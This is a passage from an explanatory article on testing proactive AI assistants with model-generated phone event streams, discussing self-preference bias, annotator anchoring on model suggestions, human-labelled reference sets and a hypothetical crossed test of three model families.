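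A generator can hide an answer in a phone stream the same way. It first makes the 10:31 call about a change of building, then puts the appointment in one event, Do Not Disturb in another and the caller's number in an old message. An assistant built on the same model may well fail to connect these three details.

This method helps when a situation is hard because the evidence is scattered, but much less when the model's predictions of what people want are wrong. For example, a model that wrongly predicts that nobody minds a second alert will label that alert as helpful, even with access to the rest of the plot.

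### Model help in labelling recorded streams

Even when events are recorded from real devices, a model can influence their labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment, showed some of its 410 annotators a model's suggestions before they labelled subjective material. Their labels moved towards the model's, and they worked no faster. For some categories, models' F1 scores were as much as 0.56 higher against these labels than against labels from people who saw no suggestions.

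A recorded stream labelled this way could contain the clinic's call and still hide the assistant's mistake. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, describes the precaution of showing annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. Seeing the answer can still help them notice something they overlooked. The model used for ProactiveStream only changed the order in which annotators reviewed events, which should influence them much less than a suggested label.

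### Which remedies fix which error

Using several generator families mainly reduces self-preference. When Yuan and colleagues simply combined benchmarks from different models, the average self-bias was 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven. Much of this drop is dilution, since each model faces fewer of its own questions. Their measure compares models with one another, so the bias would be zero if every model found the generated questions too easy by the same proportion. Adding more families therefore offers little assurance against a blind spot that all of them share.

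Rule-based state checks can answer factual questions without a judge model. A program can verify that Do Not Disturb now allows the clinic's calls, but not whether the user wanted that. In a study of customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that a check of the final database was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived. State checks also can't detect situations that the generator left out.

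Human-written situations address the gap more directly, and the DROP results suggest they are worth the effort. People overlook things too, but they are less likely to miss the same things a model gets wrong. A sensible compromise is to have people choose the situations and decisive labels, and have a model write the surrounding events.

Every generated test also needs a recorded set for comparison, with labels that people assigned without seeing model suggestions. The builder must keep this set out of the generator's prompts and the assistant's training data. Even a small set can help correct a judge's scores. Li, Sun and colleagues used separate human-labelled examples to adjust a judge's scores and reduced its bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while telling the judge to be fair didn't help. But a small recorded set may miss very rare situations, so it can't prove that the generated test covers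 everything.

### A crossed test

In a crossed test, several model families generate streams from the same personas and instructions, and an assistant built on each family runs on all of these streams and on the recorded set. The simulated user and any judge stay the same throughout, because Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the user model alone can alter an agent's success rate.

Suppose the test produces these error rates, measured against the generators' own labels for the generated streams and human labels for the recorded ones:

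| Streams from | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Family B | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Family C | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Recorded users | 18% | 19% | 21% |

Each column shows whether an assistant benefits from its own family's streams. Assistant A has an error rate of 6% on Family A's streams and 10% on the other generated ones. Family A's streams aren't easier in general, since B and C do no better on them than on each other's. A's advantage from sharing a family with the generator is therefore four percentage points, and B and C have the same advantage. On each family's streams, the assistant from that family has the lowest error rate of the three, so a test that used a single generator would rank that generator's own family first.

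To find the cause of the four-point advantage, people should relabel the generated events without seeing the original labels, and the builder should rescore the stored decisions against the new labels. If the advantage disappears, wrong labels caused it. Otherwise, the cause is the choice of situations or their wording, and having another model reword the events would help show which.

In the bottom row, all three assistants' error rates are eight points higher on recorded streams than on streams from other families, which may indicate that the generators and assistants share a blind spot. To check, the builder can sort the recorded events into situations and compare how often each one occurs in the recorded and generated streams. If most of the extra errors come from situations that the generators rarely wrote, the blind spot is shared. If the assistants do worse on recorded versions of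 situations that both sets contain, the generated versions are too easy or their labels are wrong.

Each cell needs enough events to distinguish these differences from chance. With 1,000 independent events per cell, a difference between 6% and 10% is about three times its standard error. With 100, it is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Events from the same day are related, so a real test would need more events.
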